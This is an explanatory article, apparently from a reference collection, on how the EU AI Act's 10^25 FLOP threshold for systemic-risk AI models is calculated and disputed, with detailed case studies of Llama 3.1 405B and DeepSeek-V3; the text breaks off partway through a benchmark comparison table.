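# AI models near the 10^25 FLOP threshold and disputes over how to classify them

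## The European threshold and the terms needed to read it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The Act places heavier duties on the developers of a smaller class of these models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

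Most models are easy to classify because their training used far more or far less than 10^25 FLOP. A few are so close to the threshold that their classification depends on how one counts the computation. For others, the threshold is a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, performed like models above the threshold even though its training used well under 10^25 FLOP. The disputes over such models concern a few technical terms and three short provisions of the EU AI Act.

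### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model may have from a few hundred million parameters to more than a trillion. It processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

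Developers call the main training run pre-training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones.

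One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The legal threshold is a total number of operations, but the term causes some confusion because engineers also rate chips in operations per second. The Commission's guidelines put the peak speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, one H100 would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would need a little over three weeks.

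Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so training uses about six operations per parameter for each token.

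A larger model therefore does not always take more compute to train. In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters took more, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The number of operations needed for training also depends on the network's design. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model's size can be given as total parameters, which the computer has to store, or as active parameters, which are the ones used for any one token. The operations grow with the active parameters, so a developer can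 make the total much larger without adding much training compute.

### From capabilities to compute

The legal chain starts with Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models" and gives no number. The European Commission reads this as a relative standard, under which the level a model must reach rises as the best models improve.

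Article 51(1) then gives two routes into the systemic-risk class:

- Under point (a), a model belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests that allow a comparison of models).
- Under point (b), it belongs there if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This is designation, and it is open to the Commission even where a model's compute is below the line.

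Compute first appears in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training is "greater than" 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is one way to satisfy route (a), and the provider may try to rebut it. "Provider" is the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the Union market under its own name.

Article 51 contains no presumption that models below the threshold lack high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models in the world would satisfy point (a) as written. But the Commission's guidelines tie a provider's duty to notify the Commission to the presumption for models above the threshold, so in practice such a model would probably not be classified until the Commission designated it.

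The presumption applies only to models trained on "greater than" 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained on exactly 10^25 falls outside it, although Commission documents sometimes speak loosely of models that "meet" the threshold. No real case will depend on a single operation. Providers report their compute to only two significant figures, so a reported 1.0 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 9.95 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25, and the strict wording is little help in classifying a model that close to the threshold.

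A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, extends the "cumulative" count beyond pre-training to fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model.

The 10^25 threshold is separate from a lower one of 10^23 FLOP, which appears in the Commission's guidelines but not in the Act. The Commission treats the lower figure, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is a general-purpose AI model.

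### Why a proxy, and how old it is

Lawmakers cared about capabilities but chose to measure training compute for practical reasons. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that a provider can estimate easily. Developers also allocate chips before a large run begins, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before there is a model to test, which no benchmark allows. The European Commission still calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It wrote this in defending the lower threshold, but the description applies at least as much to the higher one, which is meant to identify models that are among the best of their day.

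The 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed, so it will become a less accurate way to identify the most advanced models as they improve. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, European Commission officials described the threshold as a way to capture those models. Training a model of that size then cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. By the following summer, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

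The EU did amend the Act that summer, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changes nothing between Article 50(7) and Article 56(6), so Article 51 remains as it was. The only existing definition it rewrites in Article 3 is that of "safety component", so Article 3(64) is also unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still has "greater than" 10^25.

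Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the figure by delegated act, without a new law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The omnibus kept the Commission's power to change the figure.

California and New York, the two American states with comparable laws on frontier models, use 10^26, ten times the European figure.

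### What classification costs, and from when

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. A provider outside the European Union must also appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55(1) adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must:

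- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

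The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the large risks in question: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, incidents with chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

The Act exempts a provider from the documentation duties and the need for a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. A systemic-risk model loses those exemptions. Crossing the 10^25 line therefore adds more duties for a company outside Europe that gives its model away than for one that sells access to a closed model, because the closed provider already owed the documentation.

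All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

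Providers of models already on the Union market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The omnibus did not change this date, although it postponed the rules for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category that covers uses of AI in particular settings. The later deadline matters here because several of the best-documented borderline models, including DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024.

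### Three ways of being borderline

People call a model borderline for quite different reasons, and what would settle the matter differs in each case.

Sometimes the compute count is uncertain, and better information would resolve the case. The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP may then stand for a true value anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. By the same arithmetic, the true value could be on either side of the threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. The guidelines go by the estimate itself, so a provider at 8 × 10^24 need not notify the Commission, but it must watch its compute closely from then on. Outsiders who work from hints about hardware and spending face much wider margins than 30%.

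In other cases, everyone could agree on what the developer did and still disagree on what counts. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model and another 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute spent on synthetic data counts if the data stay private, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. It need not count if the data are publicly accessible, which leaves the model below the threshold. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, is well below the threshold if only its active parameters are counted and above it if all its parameters are. More measurement does not resolve these disagreements, because they are about the rule. The Commission will enforce the Act according to its guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

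Even when the compute count is clear, it may not reflect a model's capabilities. A model trained with compute well below the threshold may match the most advanced models, in which case the presumption misses it even though the definition in Article 3(64) would seem to cover it. Another model may have crossed the threshold in 2023 and since fallen far behind, so that the presumption still applies even though the model no longer meets the definition. Under the Act, the Commission can designate the first model, and the provider of the second can seek to rebut the presumption.

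## Llama 3.1 405B, a disclosed figure above the line

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, is the easiest model to place relative to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because Meta published nearly everything needed to calculate its training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper accompanying the release, reports that pre-training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold and almost 50 times the figure for the largest Llama 2 model. Because nobody disputes that the model is above the threshold, it is a good test of the two counting methods in the European Commission's guidelines.

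### Counting from the model's design

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. For large dense language models, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

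6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This rounds to the figure that Meta published.

The 6 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter per token in the forward pass, when a token goes through the network, and 4 in the backward pass. The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. It takes twice as many operations because it does two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, which is used to adjust the parameters. The other finds how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculations for the layer below. Each takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

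The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the network that compares each token with the others in the same passage. In a benchmark for training this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used in the main run. That is 2.65 × 10^12 operations per token, about 9% more than the formula's 6P. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25.

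The computation that attention needs per token grows with the length of the sequence. After the main run on sequences of 8,192 tokens, Meta trained the model on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, and at that length attention takes roughly as much computation as everything else in the network. The Commission therefore limits the formula to "large" models, though its definition of "large" seems to contain a mistake. Under its footnote, a model is large if its number of parameters is much greater than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. One twelfth of 8,192 is 683, and any language model has more parameters than that. In the 2020 paper that the guidelines cite for the formula, Kaplan and colleagues instead compare one twelfth of the context length with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so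 it passes easily at 8,192 tokens but only narrowly at 131,072, where one twelfth is 10,923.

Meta also knew the total well before it had a model to test. It set a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, trained small models with at most 10^22 FLOP each, and extrapolated from them to find the best size for that budget. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion. The Act's drafters assumed this kind of planning when they chose compute as the trigger. By the 6PD formula, the run passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, stayed below the threshold at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

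### Counting from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the training run achieved.

Meta's model card, reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, reports 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for this model. The card's larger figure of 39.3 million hours includes the two smaller models in the family. Chip-hours already combine N and L, so multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit format that Meta used and at twice that for an 8-bit format, so using the 8-bit figure would double the estimate.

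At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in the reported hours. Meta's paper gives utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the sequence length. With 16,384 chips and sequences of 8,192 tokens, utilisation was 41%.

| Method | Assumption | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations per sequence, with attention | NVIDIA's count, 15.6 trillion tokens | 4.1 × 10^25 |
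| Hardware | 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's examples | 5.5 × 10^25 |

With Meta's own utilisation figures, the hardware method gives an estimate 10% to 25% higher than 6PD. Attention probably explains part of the difference, and lost time probably explains another part, because utilisation measures speed while training is running, but the chip-hours may also include time when it was stopped. Meta's paper lists more than 400 interruptions, 148 of them caused by faulty chips. At the speed Meta measured, 16,384 chips would take 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but 30.84 million chip-hours is 78 days on that many chips.

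The hours may also cover the training on long sequences and the fine-tuning, neither of which is in the 15.6 trillion tokens, because the model card describes the figure only as the total GPU time required for training. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, but this extra work does not seem to matter much here. Meta avoided it for sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the Commission does not require providers to count it.

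The two methods would agree if utilisation had averaged about 35% over all the reported hours. The 50% in the Commission's examples is much too high for this run, but the error does not change the model's classification, since utilisation would have to fall to about 9% to bring the estimate down to 10^25 FLOP. The same error could change the classification of a smaller run. For example, a provider that calculated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation would get 7.7 × 10^24 at 35%, which is below the threshold.

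For a dense model with published parameter and token counts, 6PD looks like the better starting point because it does not depend on an average that few developers disclose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, uses it for Llama 3.1 405B and rates its estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as high-precision. The legal total is probably somewhat higher, since it includes compute for fine-tuning and generating some synthetic data, but this does not change the classification because the model is already well above the 10^25 threshold.

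### An open model in the strictest class

Meta made the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B available for anyone to download, and some commentators were surprised that such a model could fall into the Act's strictest class. Four days after the release, Calviño (2024) published an article titled *The EU AI Act migth prevent Meta from implementing their AI models in Europe*. The title overstated the law, because classification as a systemic-risk model brings duties but does not keep a model off the market.

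The commentary *LLMs breach a threshold*, published the same month on the blog Strange Loop Canon, wrongly described the model as the first to pass the European line and took this as further evidence that rules based on FLOP are inadequate. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counted eight models from seven developers that met the criterion on Epoch AI's estimates when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. They included GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, whose parameters, like Llama's, were free to download. Llama stood out because Meta had published the compute figure and was presenting the model as a match for the best closed ones, calling it "the first openly available model that rivals the top AI models", as Silicon UK reported.

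Part of the surprise came from the Act's exemption for open-source models, which does not extend to systemic-risk models. But Llama 3.1 would probably not have qualified for the exemption at any size. Meta's licence requires a company to ask for separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, and the Commission's guidelines list limits of this type among the terms that disqualify a licence. Meta also asks people for their contact information before they download the model, and the guidelines treat a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. The European Open Source AI Index describes the licence as bespoke and not recognised by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

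The 10^25 FLOP threshold probably burdened Meta less than the commentary suggested. Meta seems to owe the ordinary documentation for its smaller Llama 3.1 models too, although they are well below the threshold. For the 405B, exceeding the threshold adds the four duties in Article 55.

There is a reasonable case for applying most of these duties to an open model. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that publishing a model's parameters and architecture already provides transparency. This is a much better reason to waive paperwork than to waive safety testing, particularly as a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The cybersecurity duty fits less well, since there is little point in guarding against the theft of parameters that anyone can download.

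### Meta's objections and the 2027 deadline

Meta was already complaining about European rules when it released the model. In July 2024, a spokesperson said a forthcoming Llama model that could handle images as well as text would not launch in the EU because the "European regulatory environment is unpredictable". heise online's *Meta: Multimodal AI model not coming to the EU* reported the statement but could not establish whether Meta meant the AI Act or other EU legislation. Meta did release the text-only 405B in Europe, and the model's licence names Meta Platforms Ireland as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area.

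A year later, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025 and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also predicted, in longer extracts published by the marketing news site PPC Land, that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them. In these statements, Kaplan did not object to the 10^25 line or to the way the Commission counts operations.

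Meta's refusal to sign the Code changes how it has to prove that it complies with the law, but not how the law classifies its models. The Commission expects providers that haven't signed to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission can also count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

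As a 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B falls under the later deadline of 2 August 2027, so the duties for the most advanced models will first apply to it in full when it is three years old. Even then, the Commission will not require a provider to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn material, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

### From second place to 169th

The presumption was right about Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Test results in Meta's paper put it roughly level with the best closed models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 88.6%, against 88.7% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude. It scored higher than both on a test of following instructions, but lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 51.1% against 53.6% for GPT-4o and 59.4% for Claude. Meta reported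 these results for its own model, but an outside ranking supports them. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release.

Llama 3.1 405B now ranks 169th of 248 models on the same index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It has 128 points, while the leading model has 173. Its old rivals GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar scores of 128 and 130.

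| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 85% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 51% | 97% |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 50% | 98% |
| SimpleBench | everyday reasoning | 23% | 95% |
| Cybench | hacking exercises | 8% | 93% |

Llama 3.1 405B still scores close to the best models on MMLU, but only because the test is too easy to separate strong models. It is far behind them on Cybench, which is more relevant to the Act because cyberattacks are among the risks the systemic-risk class is meant to cover.

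Llama 3.1 405B is also expensive for what it can do. Because it is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, it needs about 8.1 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, came close to it on many tests with about a sixth of the parameters. Together AI's *Llama 3.1 405B* page lists a price of $3.50 per million tokens, and much smaller models now outperform the model for a fraction of that price.

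The model no longer appears to meet the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64). The presumption still applies as it did in 2024, because a finished model's training compute does not fall. The presumption can therefore become over-inclusive as models age. Even if every estimate in the first table were accurate, the model would still be in the wrong class. Meta could try to rebut the presumption, and the benchmark results would give it a strong argument.

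Compute has also become a weaker reason to single out Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about twelve times as much. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York on every estimate above.

One argument for keeping an old model in the class is that its impact depends on how widely it is used as well as on its capability. A freely available model can be built into many products, and the Commission may designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. Its criteria include the number of business and individual users. Applying this argument to Llama 3.1 405B would require evidence of how people use the model today, which can't be inferred from the number of operations Meta performed in 2024.

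## DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of which parameters and operations to count

A dense model like Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so it is clear which number to put into the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The formula puts its training compute at a third of the European threshold if only the parameters used for each token are counted, and at six times the threshold if all parameters are counted.

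DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, with parameters that were free to download and an unusually detailed account of the training. Training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2,048 H800 chips, a variant of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with American export rules. The H800 matches the H100's speed in the arithmetic used for training but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the rate. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The company did not publish the total number of operations, so any total has to be calculated from these inputs.

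### From 671 billion parameters to 37 billion

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain experts. Each of those 58 has 256 routed experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. An expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 parameters. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses these dimensions, which are in the files DeepSeek published, to check the size of the routed experts:

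58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

About 17 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are outside the routed experts, including those in attention and the shared experts, and nearly all of them are used for every token. Each token also uses 8 of every 256 routed experts, which adds about 20 billion parameters. The total is the 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reports.

The two possible counts are then:

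6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

### Why the active parameters are the right ones

The higher count comes from reading the European Commission's guidelines literally, since they define P as "the total number of model parameters". That count would place DeepSeek-V3 well above Llama 3.1 405B, even though the Llama model took eleven times as many chip-hours to train.

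The lower count matches the operations the chips perform. When the router does not select an expert for a token, the forward pass does not multiply the token's numbers by that expert's parameters. Because the expert contributed nothing to the prediction, the backward pass calculates no correction for it. The figure of six operations per parameter per token therefore applies only to the parameters used to process that token.

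After each batch of tokens, the training software does update all 671 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from the company, gives measurements that imply batches of about 63 million tokens, or about 235,000 batches in all. Even at 20 operations per parameter per update, the updates would add only about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the total.

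The hardware also rules out the higher count. Running without pause at their fastest rated speed, the chips could have performed about 2.0 × 10^25 operations in the reported hours. Counting all the parameters gives a total three times as large.

The literal reading isn't a good reading of the guidelines, because the Commission offers the formula only for "some dense large language models". For neural networks generally, it says to multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each full pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, that means counting only the active parameters. The annex never says so, however, and none of its worked examples deals with this kind of model. This seems an odd omission given how common the design has become, and one sentence would fix it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets the rules for its database of models, includes such a sentence, specifying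 that only the active experts count.

CSIS's *DeepSeek*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, points out that the total number of parameters is still legally relevant, as one of the criteria for designating a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission could therefore openly consider the 671 billion parameters as a measure of size without treating them as a measure of computation.

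### Counting from the chips

The hardware method gives a less comfortable result. The reported 2.788 million chip-hours are about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's examples, the estimate depends on which peak speed goes into the formula:

- With the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, it is about 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
- With the 8-bit peak, it is about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

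The second estimate is just below the threshold, and 51% utilisation would put it above. Outsiders made similar calculations. A reply in *Artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, assumed a slightly lower peak 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, and got about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly double the count from active parameters.

Zhao and colleagues report that each chip averaged a measured 385 trillion operations per second during the run, which is 38.9% of the 16-bit peak and 19.5% of the 8-bit peak. The formula multiplies the peak by the utilisation, so either peak gives the same answer when paired with its own percentage. The estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 is wrong because it combines the 8-bit peak with a utilisation more typical of 16-bit training.

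At the measured speed, the reported hours add up to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhao and colleagues also put training at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 222 billion per token, and attention probably accounts for most of the difference. The two totals don't independently confirm each other, because engineers normally calculate a chip's training speed from the operations per token.

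The total also depends slightly on how attention is counted. In a language model, each token is compared only with earlier tokens, so about half of the possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary. Some engineers count them anyway by convention, which raises the measured speed to 432 trillion operations per second and the total to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure, which excludes them, is closer to the work the chips needed to do.

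| Method | Assumption | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Operations per token, with attention | 250 billion per token | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | measured speed, necessary comparisons only | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | measured speed, all comparisons | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 50% of the 16-bit peak | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 50% of the 8-bit peak | 9.9 × 10^24 |
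| 6PD | 671 billion total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |

DeepSeek could not reasonably report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because it knows how fast its chips ran and the figure is far outside the 30% margin. But an outsider who knew only the chip-hours and the number format would have had good reason to call DeepSeek-V3 a borderline model.

The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the training data. Anyone can check the parameter count from the published files, but the number of training tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own report. DeepSeek would have had to train on about 45 trillion tokens, three times what it reported, for the formula to give 10^25 FLOP with 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI considers the reported 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this scale.

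### Why the chips ran so far below their peak

Part of the explanation is that DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers only for most of the large multiplications. It kept attention and several other sensitive parts in higher precision, so the run as a whole could not have reached the 8-bit peak.

Moving data was the larger problem. The experts in a layer are spread across many chips, and each token's data must travel to its chosen experts and back. Epoch AI calculated that if all of this traffic went over the slower network between servers, just sending the tokens to their experts in the forward pass would take more than 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass included, communication alone could easily take longer than the 55 days of the actual run.

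DeepSeek avoided most of that delay by sending data while the chips were calculating and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, since chips within a server can exchange data over faster links. Communication still used as many as 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip during training. Some chips also sat idle at the start and end of each batch, because the layers are spread over groups of chips that work like an assembly line. Zhao and colleagues measured this idle time at about 2 seconds in every 20.

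Epoch AI had estimated utilisation at around 23% of the 8-bit peak, assuming DeepSeek used a slower version of the H800. The later paper describes the faster version, for which the same calculation gives about 17%. A default of 50% would be too high for either version.

### Lower precision does not lower the count

An 8-bit floating-point number holds very few significant digits. The format DeepSeek used has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. Rounding errors can build up quickly at this precision, so the company gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and added up the results in a more precise format. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy was within 0.25% of 16-bit training in trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

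Under the guidelines, a provider must count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Act's definition of a floating-point operation also sets no minimum precision. DeepSeek's 8-bit operations therefore count in full, and training in 16-bit arithmetic would have taken longer but used the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule does not change the classification of DeepSeek-V3, but it could change that of a larger model. If an 8-bit operation counted as half, a model trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be counted at 7.5 × 10^24, below the threshold for the presumption.

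Counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally seems like the better rule. If DeepSeek's trials are a fair guide, an 8-bit operation contributes almost as much to training as a 16-bit one, so discounting 8-bit operations would reward providers for a change that hardly affects what the model can do. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for precision in its database.

Under the rule, the threshold takes less time to reach as chips get faster at low-precision arithmetic. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's would need about 143 days to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of its 16-bit peak, but about 71 days at 40% of its 8-bit peak.

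### What saved operations and what saved time

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes many efficiency measures, but only those that reduce the number of training operations matter for the threshold. Others let the chips finish the same operations sooner or make the trained model cheaper to run.

The mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of the reduction in operations. Zhao and colleagues put Llama 3.1 405B at 2,448 billion operations per training token, almost ten times their figure for DeepSeek-V3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, compared chip-hours instead and found that Llama used about 11 times as many.

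The two factors are close because the chips worked at nearly the same speed in both runs. Dividing each model's 6PD count by its reported chip-seconds gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for Llama and 330 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic seems to have done little more than offset the H800's slower connections and the extra traffic between experts, so the company saved chip time mainly by performing fewer operations.

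*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the design through Google's translation model GShard in 2020 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral in January 2024, the month DeepSeek published its own version. DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous main model, had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion of them per token.

DeepSeek refined how the router divides work among experts. A router tends to send too much of the work to a few experts, which leaves the rest poorly trained and their chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but this can make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead adjusts the router's scores, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

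DeepSeek-V3 also gets more learning from each token by using an extra module during training to predict one token further ahead than usual, which gives the model a second error to learn from. The module has only one layer, so it probably adds no more than a few per cent to the operations. Willison and others give the model's size as 685 billion parameters because the published files include 14 billion for this module.

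Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory. While generating text, a model stores some data about every earlier token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This makes the model much cheaper to run on long texts but does little to reduce training compute.

It is hard to say how much each choice contributed to DeepSeek-V3's quality. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls the ranking of these choices debatable, and DeepSeek did not test every choice separately at full scale. Llama 3 70B, a dense model, took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and performs significantly worse. Epoch AI attributes the gap to better algorithms and suspects that better data also helped.

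### Level with models trained on far more compute

DeepSeek compared its model with Llama 3.1 405B, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 88.5% | 88.6% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 59.1% | 51.1% | 49.9% | 65.0% |
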